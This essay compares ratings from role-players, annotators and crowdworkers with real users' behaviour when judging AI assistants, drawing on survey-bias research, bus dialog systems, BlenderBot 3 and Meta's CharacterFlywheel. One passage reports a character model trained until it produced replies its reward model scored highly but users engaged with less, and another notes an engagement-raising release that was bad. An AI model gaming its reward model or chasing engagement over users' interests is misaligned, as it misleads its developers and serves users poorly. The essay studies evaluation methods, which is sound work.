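The empathy gap predicts that simulated judges underestimate how bad an experience would be, and the impact bias predicts that they exaggerate it. Both predictions could be right, but at different times. The empathy gap is about how strongly a state affects people while it lasts, and much of the impact bias comes from people failing to foresee that they will adapt. Simulated ratings might then be higher than those travellers give in the departure hall, but lower than those they give three days after arriving. I don't know of a study that has tested this with an AI assistant.

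### Pleasing the researcher

In 1959 the psychologist Martin Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for the cues in an experiment that participants use to work out what the researcher hopes to find. Many participants want the study to succeed and behave accordingly.

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people favor technology they believe is the interviewer's. In Bangalore, 200 men, half of them rickshaw drivers and half university students, watched the same video clip on two identical phones. An interviewer told them that one phone used a new video player she had made. Her phone was preferred by 103 men and the other by 41, while 56 saw no difference. The preference was strongest, at 35 to 7, when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator. In a second experiment, the interviewer's clip was visibly blurred and jerky. This clip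 was chosen by 4 of 50 drivers when they had no hint about whose it was, and by 27 of 50 when the foreign interviewer said it was hers.

People taking online surveys may not change their answers to suit the researchers. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. On average, this didn't change the results, and even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis didn't change them consistently. Mummolo and Peterson had suspected this, because people taking an online survey usually see only one version of the material and never meet the researcher.

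*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* examined 252 results from 52 studies and found a small average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the researcher's hypothesis. But it estimated that the effect in another study could plausibly range from 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it.

A crowd worker who rates one assistant through a web page is in a similar position to Mummolo and Peterson's participants. A customer whom the developer invites to the office to compare "our new version" with the old one is closer to the rickshaw drivers. I would expect her to favor the new version more than she otherwise would, which makes this cause a particular problem for an airline that only wants a ranking.

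### Wanting to look good

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that reflect well on oneself, which may or may not also please the researcher. Dell and colleagues mention work by Bernhart and colleagues in Indonesia, where government workers struggled to collect useful satisfaction data in health centres because patients tended to hold back criticism. A role-player might give a clumsy assistant a 4 for the same reason, and this would raise ratings generally.

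People may judge sensitive subjects differently when they know a researcher will read their answers. Someone in a study may prefer the assistant that tells her to hear her partner's side of the story, but at home, after a quarrel, she might give the thumbs-up to the one that agrees with her. Being observed may also partly explain the imagined generosity in FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment, since people can claim they would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain without having to pay it.

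### No time to learn or be disappointed

A role-player normally uses the assistant once, for a few minutes, while it is still new to her. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) had 48 people compare pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in being labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the "new" one, and the label raised ratings of the search engine by up to 7.1%.

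Real customers also read labels, so a "new assistant" banner could inflate their first ratings, but they can come back and use the assistant again. Ma and colleagues describe earlier research on activity trackers, virtual reality and educational games in which interest often started high and declined as the novelty faded. Ratings from a single session will probably be too high for a product that impresses people at first. They may be too low for one that takes practice, because regular users learn how to phrase requests and which requests aren't worth making.

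A person role-playing a traveler also never tries to board the flight and learns that it is full, so they rate an offer of a seat that doesn't exist as highly as an offer of a real one.

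## What survey research has found about imagined choices and real ones

Governments sometimes have to value things nobody sells, such as a clean river, and one way is to ask people what they would pay. Economists wondered whether people would actually pay it. Bohm published an influential comparison of stated and actual values in 1972, and more than a hundred studies have followed. Researchers who study voting, hiring and moral choices have made far fewer such comparisons, but some of theirs more closely resemble a role-player judging an airline's assistant.

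### How to compare a stated price with a real one

Suppose researchers want to know the most people would pay for a mug. They ask one random group, and no money changes hands. They ask a second group whose members may have to buy the mug. If the first group's average answer is £6 and the second's is £4, the ratio is 1.5, so the first group overstated what it would pay by 50%.

The second group needs a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who has to pay whatever price he names will name a low one. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, describe two common solutions. In a Vickrey auction, everyone hands in a sealed bid, and the highest bidder buys the mug at the price of the second-highest bid. In a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant names his maximum, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher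 than his maximum, he must buy the mug at that price. Otherwise he can't buy it. Someone who values the mug at £4 gains nothing by saying £6, because he might then have to pay £5, or by saying £3, because he might miss the chance to buy it for £3.50.

### How much people overstate

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) pooled 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 in hypothetical settings.

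Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, were stricter about which studies to include. Studies had to measure what people would pay, not what they would accept to give something up, use the same method for the imagined and real answers, and report both in money. Of 59 studies, 28 qualified, providing 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of imagined to real values was 2.60, but the median was 1.35.

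Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer products and services. Across 115 comparisons from 77 studies, they found an average overstatement of 21%. The same year, in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) collected 462 comparisons from 87 studies, about half of them on public goods. Their results look much like Murphy's.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
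|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 | about 3 | not given |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 (from logarithms) | not given |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from a few very large ratios. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the ten largest averaged 10.3 and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Half of all the ratios lay between 0.85 and 1.50, so the typical study found less overstatement than the factor of two or three that is popularly believed, and in some studies people paid slightly more than others said they would. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in the ten large ratios and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers. A new survey like those behind the 83 ratios would probably give a figure about a third too high, but there is roughly a one in eight chance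 that the figure would be several times too high, and the researchers would have no good way of knowing which had happened.

Schmidt and Bijmolt's figure is lower partly because they averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the effect of extreme values. For example, the ordinary average of 1, 1 and 8 is 3.3, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2. They also dropped two extreme comparisons, including one in which the average stated value was $109 and the average real value was $12.

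Atozou and colleagues' figures, on the other hand, make ordinary surveys look more accurate than they usually are. About a third of the comparisons come from surveys that tried to reduce exaggeration, for example by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to exaggerate. Without those comparisons, the median rises from 1.41 to 1.58 and the mean from 2.11 to 2.52.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

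After two decades of meta-analyses, researchers still disagree about whether people exaggerate more about public goods, which everyone can enjoy without using them up, than about things they would own. List and Gallet thought so, as did Penn and Hu, who had 908 comparisons. Foster and Burrows found the opposite. In Murphy's data, the answer depended on the statistical model. Atozou and colleagues found medians of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones, with no reliable difference between them. They suspect that earlier analyses went wrong by treating several comparisons from the same study as independent.

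A review's finding can result solely from which studies it includes. List and Gallet reported that people exaggerate more when they say what they would accept for giving something up than when they say what they would pay. Murphy and colleagues traced this result to two of only eight observations. Both came from a single study that used one method for the imagined amounts and another for the real ones, so the difference in methods may explain some of the gap between them.

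The form of the question seems to matter. In Schmidt and Bijmolt's data, asking people directly "What is the most you would pay?" did better than indirect methods, which gave ratios of hypothetical to real willingness to pay about 11% higher, all else equal. This is perhaps not what most marketing researchers expected. Schmidt and Bijmolt quote a pricing textbook that calls the results of direct questions "at best useless". Many marketing researchers prefer conjoint analysis, an indirect method in which people choose repeatedly among products that differ in price and other features, and the researcher works out from the choices what each feature is worth to them. Making these choices is more like shopping than answering a direct question is.

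Murphy and colleagues had found less bias with choice formats, which seems to contradict Schmidt and Bijmolt. But their category was broader and included yes-or-no questions about a single price, which Schmidt and Bijmolt count as direct. In any case, making a task look more like real life did not automatically produce more lifelike answers. Someone designing a role-play session might consider this before paying for an elaborate set.

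The size of the error also depends on the type of product. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that answers to a direct question overstate what people really pay by 9% for everyday purchases and by 28% for specialty goods, which people search for at length before buying. Schmidt and Bijmolt also expected larger errors for innovations and smaller ones when people could try the product first, but they found no significant effect of either.

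Murphy and colleagues think that the best predictor of the gap is the stated amount itself. Their simplest equation is

ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 ln(stated) + 0.046 [ln(stated)]²

where ln is the natural logarithm and both amounts are averages in dollars. A stated $7.18 predicts an actual payment of $3.89, a ratio of 1.84. A stated $26.55 predicts $10.24, a ratio of 2.59. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the stated amount is also the top half of the ratio. A survey that happened to get inflated answers would have both a high stated amount and a high ratio, even if expensive things were no more prone to exaggeration than cheap ones.

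Researchers disagree about whether to ask the same people both the imagined and the real question. *External Validity of Contingent Valuation* argues for doing so, because a difference between the answers is then less likely to come from a difference between two groups. But people remember their first answer when they give the second. Murphy and colleagues found some evidence of a smaller gap between imagined and real answers in such studies, and suggested that participants try to stay consistent. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the ratio of imagined to real values was about 9% higher, perhaps because being asked again prompted people to answer differently. An airline that asks a traveller to imagine a cancelled flight and later to rate a real one could see either effect.

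### How real is the real choice?

Most of these "real" payments took place in experiments, with a researcher in charge and sometimes with money the researcher had supplied. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed tests of the method in which people choose among described options. They arrange the data by five degrees of realism. For a study of which road drivers take, these might be:

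1. an online survey about imaginary routes
2. a driving simulator in which participants wait out the journey and pay real tolls
3. trips in the participants' own cars at times the researcher sets
4. drivers' own trips, which they report or record knowing that someone will look
5. phone location data from drivers who aren't taking part in a study at all

Every test in the review started with imagined choices. Thirty-nine studies compared them with choices in a somewhat more realistic experiment, and only seven compared them with behaviour that people didn't know anyone was observing. Most of what economists call hypothetical bias is therefore the difference between imagined choices and those made in such experiments. The difference between imagined choices and those in ordinary life could be larger or smaller.

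Haghani and colleagues conclude that the evidence for hypothetical bias in this kind of study is undeniable, though the results vary. The bias isn't always toward overstatement. They quote transport researchers who report that most studies find a substantially lower value for saving travel time when people are asked about imaginary trips than when researchers infer it from real ones. The hot-cold empathy gap might explain this, since a calm person at a desk may not much mind an imaginary half-hour in traffic. For health services, Kanya et al. (2019) described the earlier evidence as inconclusive on whether stated payments match real ones.

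### Swiss citizenship referendums

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret votes on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, they sent residents a leaflet describing the applicants. Researchers can therefore see what information voters were given, which they can rarely establish for a real decision.

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, used the votes to test surveys. They described invented applicants to a representative sample of the same population, varying traits such as age, education, country of origin and command of the language. Some respondents read a short text about one applicant, and others saw two applicants side by side in a table. The researchers then compared how much each trait changed support in the survey with how much it had changed the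 actual vote.

The survey results closely matched those of the referendums. The format that showed two applicants side by side came closest, with estimates of the traits' effects that were on average within 2 percentage points of those from the referendums. The estimates were also close for the effect of origin, even though respondents might have hidden their views on it. Showing many traits in a table may make respondents more candid, because someone who rejects an applicant from Turkey can tell himself that the reason was the applicant's language skills.

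The survey took place years after the votes, and if opinions changed in between, the close match is partly luck. A more important limit is that the real decision was a lot like a survey. Voters read a few lines about a stranger, marked a paper in private and faced no obvious consequences themselves. The survey had to imitate reading and ticking, which surveys do well. The match also concerns the effects of applicants' traits, and doesn't establish that a survey would have predicted what share of applicants the voters rejected.

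### Employers and applicants with a criminal record

Pager and Quillian (2005), in *Walking the Talk?*, compared what employers in Milwaukee said with what they did. Pager had sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs at 350 firms. The men in each pair had equivalent qualifications, but one reported a drug conviction. Some pairs were white and some were black. Months later, interviewers telephoned the same firms and described an applicant of the same race as the man with the conviction and much like him in other ways. The survey reached 199 employers.

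About 62% of the employers surveyed said they would be likely to hire a man with a conviction, whether he was white or black. But when men applied for jobs, employers called back 17% of the white men with a conviction and 5% of the black men with one.

Some of the gap between 62% and 17% may have causes other than hypocrisy. An employer may be willing to hire someone but still call another applicant first, and the telephone question included no other applicants. Even white men without a conviction got a call from only 34% of the firms. Also, the person who answered the telephone may not have read the application.

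These objections do less to explain the difference by race. Any competition from other applicants was there for both groups, yet the real callback rate was more than three times as high for white men. The survey showed no difference by race. It missed the discrimination even though each employer heard about only one man and so didn't have to give two answers that would look bad together.

The survey answers also did not predict what individual employers did. Employers who said they were more likely to hire a man with a conviction were no more likely to have called one back. This result is less certain than the one about race, because at these rates 199 employers would have made a few dozen such calls at most, and the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

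### Shocks for mice and for people

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The students learned that the five mice would get a painful electric shock when a timer ran out, unless they pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the students didn't know that. Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. In a separate group that only read about the situation, 66% said they would. The people who imagined the choice were therefore about twice as likely to refuse (34% against 16%).

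The students at the cages had also answered a set of written dilemmas beforehand, mostly about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers didn't predict who would press the button, but did predict some aspects of how the decision felt, such as how much discomfort it caused.

One weakness is that the written dilemmas were about killing people, and someone could consistently refuse to push a man under a train but agree to shock a mouse. The experiment shows that one kind of imagined choice fails to predict a different real one, but predicting a different choice is harder than predicting the same one. Some students may also have suspected that a university would not really shock the mice. Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied in a commentary that such dilemmas are best suited to studying how people think about moral conflicts, and that forecasting behaviour is not their main purpose.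 That is a fair defence of the dilemmas, but it doesn't make them more useful for forecasting.

In an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, volunteers could give up money to spare a stranger electric shocks. People who only read about the choice said they would give up about 2.5 times as much as the volunteers actually did, well above the usual ratio of stated to actual payments for consumer goods. A follow-up suggested, though, that much of the gap arose because the readers had so little information.

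In both experiments, people found it easier to avoid a harmful act, or to pay to stop one, when the choice was imagined. In the experiment with money, this made the imagined choices kinder. In the experiment with mice, it would have led to more shocks in total, because more people refused to press.

### Do comparisons transfer better than averages?

Researchers often defend hypothetical studies by saying that they measure the differences between options accurately even when they get the overall level wrong. Similarly, role-players who overrate every assistant by the same amount still rank the assistants correctly.

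Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, shows what the argument assumes. Write a person's rating as

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS + error

For the airline, D is 1 for the new assistant and 0 for the old one, and S is 1 for a role-player and 0 for a real traveller. The new assistant's advantage is β₁ among real travellers and β₁ + β₃ among role-players. So role-play gives an accurate comparison only if β₃ is zero, or at least small relative to β₁.

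The usual test of hypothetical bias compares the average simulated rating with the average real one. That difference is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who rated the new assistant. It mixes the two errors together, so a large difference doesn't mean that the comparison is wrong, and no difference doesn't mean that it is right. An invented case makes this plain:

| | Old assistant | New assistant | Average | Advantage of the new one |
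|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Role-players | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

Here β₂ is 0.4 and β₃ is −0.8. When equal numbers of people rate each version, the averages match exactly, but the role-players recommend the wrong assistant.

Few experiments vary both the stakes and something else, which is what it takes to measure β₃. Fitzgerald re-analysed three that did:

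- People divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope or in the stranger's. Imaginary money raised the share they gave by 9.3 percentage points on average. It changed the effect of the starting envelope by 9.5 points in the negative direction, with a standard error of 5.2.
- Shoppers chose whether to buy strawberry yogurt, in some cases in a virtual-reality supermarket. They were 18 points likelier to buy when they didn't have to pay. The effect of virtual reality changed by 5 points, with a standard error of 8.
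- People estimated a number between 0 and 100 after seeing an arbitrary one, which tends to pull estimates towards it. With nothing at stake, their estimates were 6 points higher on average. The pull changed by 0.02 points for each point of the arbitrary number, with a standard error of 0.07.

Fitzgerald concludes that the error in averages is a bad guide to the error in effects, and the first experiment illustrates this because the two errors have opposite signs. But the results also support the usual defence more than he suggests. The averages moved by a clearly detectable amount in all three experiments, while the change in the effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level in any of them. This support is weak because the estimates are imprecise. The yogurt data are compatible with imaginary shopping lowering the effect of virtual reality by 11 points or raising it by 21.

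The Swiss referendums are better evidence that imagined choices predict real ones. Murphy and colleagues also cite a comparison by Carson and colleagues, in which stated values had a correlation of 0.89 with values inferred from market behaviour. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a high correlation is much easier to get when the items differ widely in value. In Murphy's own data, the stated amounts run from 8 cents to $301. A survey can be wrong by a factor of ten and still rank a 10-cent item below a $300 one. Ranking two versions of an airline assistant could take much more accuracy, because they might be only 0.1 apart on a five-point scale.

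Survey answers can get comparisons wrong as well as levels. The Milwaukee employers' answers misstated both the overall level of hiring and the difference between black and white applicants. Schmidt and Bijmolt's results on product types suggest a milder version of the problem. If people overstate what they would pay by 9% for everyday goods and by 28% for specialty goods, a survey will make a specialty product look better than it should next to an everyday one. Comparing two products of the same type, such as two brands of coffee, would be safer.

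Differences between options probably carry over to real choices more often than averages do, but there are too few direct tests to say how much more often. They should carry over when imagining the situation affects both options equally. That was plausible for most traits of the Swiss applicants. It was not true of race in the Milwaukee survey, because employers had a reason to be careful about race on the telephone but not when they sorted applications. Predictions about individuals did worse than either differences or averages. Neither the employers' answers nor the students' responses to written dilemmas predicted what the same people did.

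### From prices and votes to ratings of an assistant

None of these studies measured satisfaction with a conversation, so the airline can't use them to work out how much to subtract from its role-players' scores. In the invented figures from earlier, 80% of role-players and 64% of travellers were satisfied, a ratio of 1.25. Its similarity to the medians for payment is meaningless, because a price has no upper limit, while a rating stops at 5. If a traveller's rating is 4, for example, a role-player can't overstate it by 35%, because that would be 5.4.

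In the lottery for the mug, an exaggerated answer can cost the participant money, but the stranded traveller loses no money whether he gives the assistant a 3 or a 5. He knows more than the role-player because he has been through the delay, but he has no stronger incentive to report his opinion accurately. Neither of them has a budget to forget about, so one reason for a gap between simulated and real answers is gone. The traveller's hours in the departure hall could still cause a gap, and no experiment with mugs includes an experience like that.

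Whether the traveller uses the assistant again on his next trip is the closest equivalent to a real payment. Role-players who are asked "Would you use this again?" don't have to act on their answer, so the airline should expect some of them to promise too much, as people do about money.

Simulated judgements are most likely to hold in real use when the real judgement also consists of reading and choosing. Someone who picks the clearer of two explanations of a baggage rule sees roughly the same text as a real customer would, much as the Swiss respondents had the same facts as the voters. She is less able to judge a rebooking, because much of what matters to the traveller never appears on the screen.

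Simulated feedback may also be useful for finding mistakes. Fitzgerald lists recent studies that found no significant difference between real and imaginary stakes in average scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. People apparently try about as hard without a reward. A paid rater might therefore check a departure time given by the assistant as carefully as a passenger would, although a test of trick questions is not direct evidence of this.

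To choose between the old assistant and the new one, the airline should ask what the two versions do differently. If the new one only words its answers more clearly, role-players and travellers may well agree about the improvement. If it is better at admitting that no seat is available, role-players could miss the benefit entirely, because they have no flight to catch. To find out, the airline needs travellers' ratings of both versions, since ratings of the old one alone would give β₂, the error for the old version, but not β₃.

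## What AI developers have found with role-players, annotators and actual users

Researchers used Let's Go, a telephone service for Pittsburgh bus times, to make the kind of comparison the airline needs. The service took the public's calls when the transit authority's operators were off duty, so researchers could test the same system with recruits given an invented journey and with people who wanted a bus. They mostly measured whether calls succeeded and did not ask for ratings. The results are still relevant to feedback, because role-players who rarely encounter a failure have little chance to complain about it.

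### Recruits and real callers on a bus line

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) begins by reviewing how 15 earlier studies tested systems that people talk to. Most recruited students or colleagues and gave them fixed tasks in a quiet lab. Only one used a market research company to find likely users.

Ai and colleagues then followed the normal practice. They brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh into a lab and had them phone Let's Go from a landline about three journeys. The researchers described the journeys with maps and pictures so that the instructions wouldn't influence the callers' wording. The recruits could practise for two minutes and were paid the same whether or not they found a bus. The researchers compared the 102 usable calls with 200 calls from the public over four days.

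The system completed 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the public's. The recruits did better even though one of their three journeys required a change of bus, which the system wasn't built to handle. A call counted as complete once the system had enough information to search the timetable and reported a result, so some completed calls may have given the caller the wrong bus.

The recruits were also more patient. They said more in each turn, took more turns and answered more yes-or-no questions, while the public interrupted more, pressed more keys and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues listened to the start of calls and found that 20% of the public's utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the recruits'. Many real callers already knew their route and wanted to find out when the bus would come, so they opened with the route number. Recruits often opened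 with the name of a place, perhaps because their instructions showed one.

So the gap of nearly 14 points combines differences in the tasks, the people and their behavior, and the study can't separate them. Because it tested only one system, it also can't show whether recruits would have ranked several systems correctly. But Ai and colleagues did notice that different help messages would suit the two groups. Real callers need help more often and are more likely to interrupt the message, so they need a short one, while recruits listen to the end and could use a longer one. A developer who refined the message with recruits might therefore make it worse for the public.

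### The best system in the test was not the best in use

In 2010, several research teams built rival systems for the same bus information phone line. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* how four systems did, first in a control test and then with the public. They number the systems to avoid identifying the teams.

The control callers were mostly speech researchers from around the world, few of whom knew Pittsburgh. A web page showed them eight scenarios, and each caller phoned every system twice. System 2, a student's class project, had trouble connecting calls and completed few of those that got through, so the organisers did not open it to the public. The other three systems each took real calls for 14 days that July and August.

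| System | Completed, control test | Completed, live | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | −4.6 |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | −24.8 |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | −2.7 |

System 3 beat System 4 by 14.8 points in the control test and lost to it by 7.3 points in live use. Each difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal, though it is a little more likely than these ratios imply because each control caller made several calls. In the notation of the previous section, β₃ is about 22 points, three times the difference between the two systems in live use.

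Speech recognition seems to explain much of this result. In the control test, Systems 3 and 4 had almost the same error rate, about 28 per 100 words. With the public, the rate rose to 42.5 for System 3 but only to 35.7 for System 4. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably kept people's answers simple. System 3 asked callers to confirm things less often than the other systems did and got through calls fastest. Black and colleagues suggest that a system's prompts may have affected the speech researchers' way of talking less than the public's. If so, System 4's cautious prompting helped a lot with the public but little with the researchers.

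In about 18% of live calls, System 3 also wrongly told the caller that there was no bus or that the system didn't cover the route. These errors made up half of its live failures. They never occurred in the control test, so the control callers' questionnaires could not have revealed them, even if every answer was honest.

Some live calls may have been wrongly counted as failures, since a call counted as one even if the caller hung up because the bus had arrived. But calls that ended without any information made up only 14% of the total for System 3 and 11% for System 4, so such hang-ups could explain only a small part of the 22-point swing.

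Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2010, so the same problem should not cause a 25-point loss today. The risk for the airline is that role-players who phrase their requests clearly will see no benefit in an assistant that checks what they meant, and will rate it lower for asking.

The control test had some value. Of the three systems tested in both conditions, System 1 came last each time, though its live result was close to System 3's. The organisers were also probably right to keep System 2 out of the live test.

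A test can also favour the wrong system when participants do a different task from real users. To learn which explanations of an AI's advice help people make good decisions, researchers often use a proxy task, in which people see an explanation and predict what the AI will recommend. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared this with a task in which people made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the decision task. People's trust in the system and their preferences did not predict how well they decided, either. Both tasks took place in a study, so higher stakes can't explain the difference. A role-player who can say why an assistant recommends the later flight has therefore not shown that the explanation would help a traveller decide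 whether to take it.

### Can outsiders tell what users liked?

In 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, on a public website for adults in the United States. Visitors could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message. Meta then showed crowdworkers a random sample of the rated messages and asked whether they liked them.

| Visitor's click | Crowdworkers agreed | Crowdworkers disagreed |
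|---|---|---|
| Like | 70% | 30% |
| Dislike | 79% | 21% |

Three crowdworkers judged each message, and Meta counted it as disliked if any of the three disliked it. That makes crowdworkers look better at spotting bad messages than one of them would be alone. Suppose they judge independently, and each has the same chance q of disliking any message that a visitor disliked. Then

1 − (1 − q)³ = 0.79

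and q is about 0.41. In practice some messages are more obviously bad than others, which makes the true average higher, up to 79% if the three workers always agree. A developer who paid for one opinion per message would therefore have caught somewhere between two-fifths and four-fifths of the messages that visitors disliked. The same rule makes agreement on likes look worse than it would be for one worker, whose figure would lie between 70% and 89%.

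Visitors could be responsible for part of the disagreement. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the visitors' messages to be bad, often because they were rude, and Meta planned to investigate whether visitors who were trying to cause trouble had also given misleading feedback. Visitors clicked on only about 7% of the chatbot's messages, so the comparison also leaves out any message they didn't like or dislike enough to mark.

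Meta's data also allow a rough check on ranking. Crowdworkers who chatted with the chatbot while playing an assigned role rated its small version 4.27 out of 5 and its large version 4.45. On the website, visitors liked 3.4% of the small version's messages and 4.0% of the large version's. The large version scored higher with both groups, but this is weak evidence because there were only two versions and Meta collected the visitors' clicks for them at different times.

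Crowdworkers in the BlenderBot comparison only had to say whether a message was good, which is easier than telling how the user felt. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people play customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telephone companies. The participants believed they were writing to a chatbot, but a person wrote the replies and tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative end. Participants later labelled their own emotions in the first of their 12 conversations, and three outsiders labelled the same messages.

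Agreement between the two was low, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was similarly low for the online posts described earlier.

The outsiders missed some emotions much more than others. In more than 70% of the cases where anyone chose the label "relief", "admiration" or "fear", only the participant chose it. Only the outsider chose "desire" in 91% of the cases where it was used, and "gratitude" in 56%. Labat and colleagues think the outsiders may have relied on obvious words such as "want" and "thank you". The outsiders sometimes saw messages as neutral when participants had labelled them as annoyed.

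Outsiders were bad at recognising relief, which is probably what a stranded traveller most hopes to feel. This matters to an airline that pays people to read transcripts, because a traveller who types "thanks" at the end of a chat may be delighted, or may just be polite and about to go to the desk instead.

However, the people who supplied the trusted labels in this study were recruits acting out a scenario, as is common in this kind of research, rather than real customers. The study shows that outsiders misjudge the feelings role-players report, but a real customer, such as a stranded traveller, might be easier to read because real anger is often less subtle.

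### Trained annotators and millions of users at Meta

The longest series of comparisons between paid annotators and real users also comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators read conversations, or chatted with a character themselves, and chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta trained a reward model on these choices and used its score as the main measure for improving the characters. Models built from users' reactions had a smaller role.

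Meta then ran seven-day A/B tests, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%. It measured "breadth", which reflects how regularly the average user engaged with the characters during the week, and "depth", which is how much users engaged if they engaged at all. Neither measures satisfaction, and a release that increases engagement can still be bad, as happened with GPT‑4o.

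According to Nie and colleagues, six of the eight versions deployed after the public launch improved on the version they replaced in both breadth and depth, four of them by more than the margin of error on both measures. Version 8 improved in depth but had slightly lower breadth, and Version 12 improved in breadth but had lower depth.

Testing whether annotators predicted these results requires versions that annotators compared directly and users also tried. Only three exist, all from small A/B tests before the launch.

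| Version | Annotators' win rate over the previous version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | +0.84% | +3.2% |
| 3 | 50.4% | +0.40% | +2.6% |
| 4 | 50.2% | +0.62% | +2.1% |

Each time, the annotators leaned towards the new version and engagement rose. Meta took this as early evidence that its offline methods were working. But the annotators barely preferred the new versions, and a change of half a point would have reversed two of their three verdicts. Three of the six changes in engagement were within the margin of error. The versions rank in the same order by win rate as by change in depth of engagement, but not by change in breadth, and with only three versions even the match is weak evidence.

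After the launch, Meta relied on the reward model instead of people to compare replies. It reported how often the model scored the new version's reply above the old version's reply to the same prompt. Some prompts came from internal testers and some from real users' chats. This tests the annotators' judgement indirectly, because the reward model had learned from their choices.

| Version | Win rate, testers' prompts | Win rate, users' prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
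|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

The win rates predicted the size of the change poorly. Versions 13 and 14 had identical win rates on testers' prompts, but Version 14 raised breadth four times as much. On users' prompts, the correlation between win rate and the change in depth was only about 0.1.

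Version 12 was the one clear failure. It had the highest win rate on users' prompts, but users engaged less deeply with it. Nie and colleagues think that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could no longer judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and say that later versions stayed within that limit. However, the table shows that Version 14 reached 68.1% on users' prompts, and it produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above the limit and did well. A strict cut-off at 65% would have stopped Version 12 along with two of the best releases.

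Results on testers' prompts gave a better warning. Versions 8 and 12 were the only ones to score below 50% on those prompts, and the only ones for which either measure of engagement fell. This pattern was noticed afterwards in eight cases, and Version 8 was so close to 50% that it might easily have scored above it. Still, the pattern suggests that developers should worry when a model's scores rise on one set of prompts and fall on another.

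Several of the gains may have had little to do with better conversation. Version 9 could generate pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with text alone. Characters in Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked.

The record of 7 out of 8 also covers only models that Meta chose to deploy, so it doesn't show whether the annotators or the reward model rejected a version that users would have liked. Nie and colleagues do not report comparing their system with a model trained only on users' reactions. Their results therefore show that a system trained mostly on annotators' choices can increase engagement, but not that it does as well as one trained on real feedback.

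### From actors to patients

Examiners have long tested trainee doctors with actors who play patients, and Google has tested AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, the same way. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), actors worked from written scenarios and consulted either AMIE or human clinicians who followed the same rules. Actors let researchers present the same illness to a machine and to several clinicians, which would be hard to arrange with a real patient.

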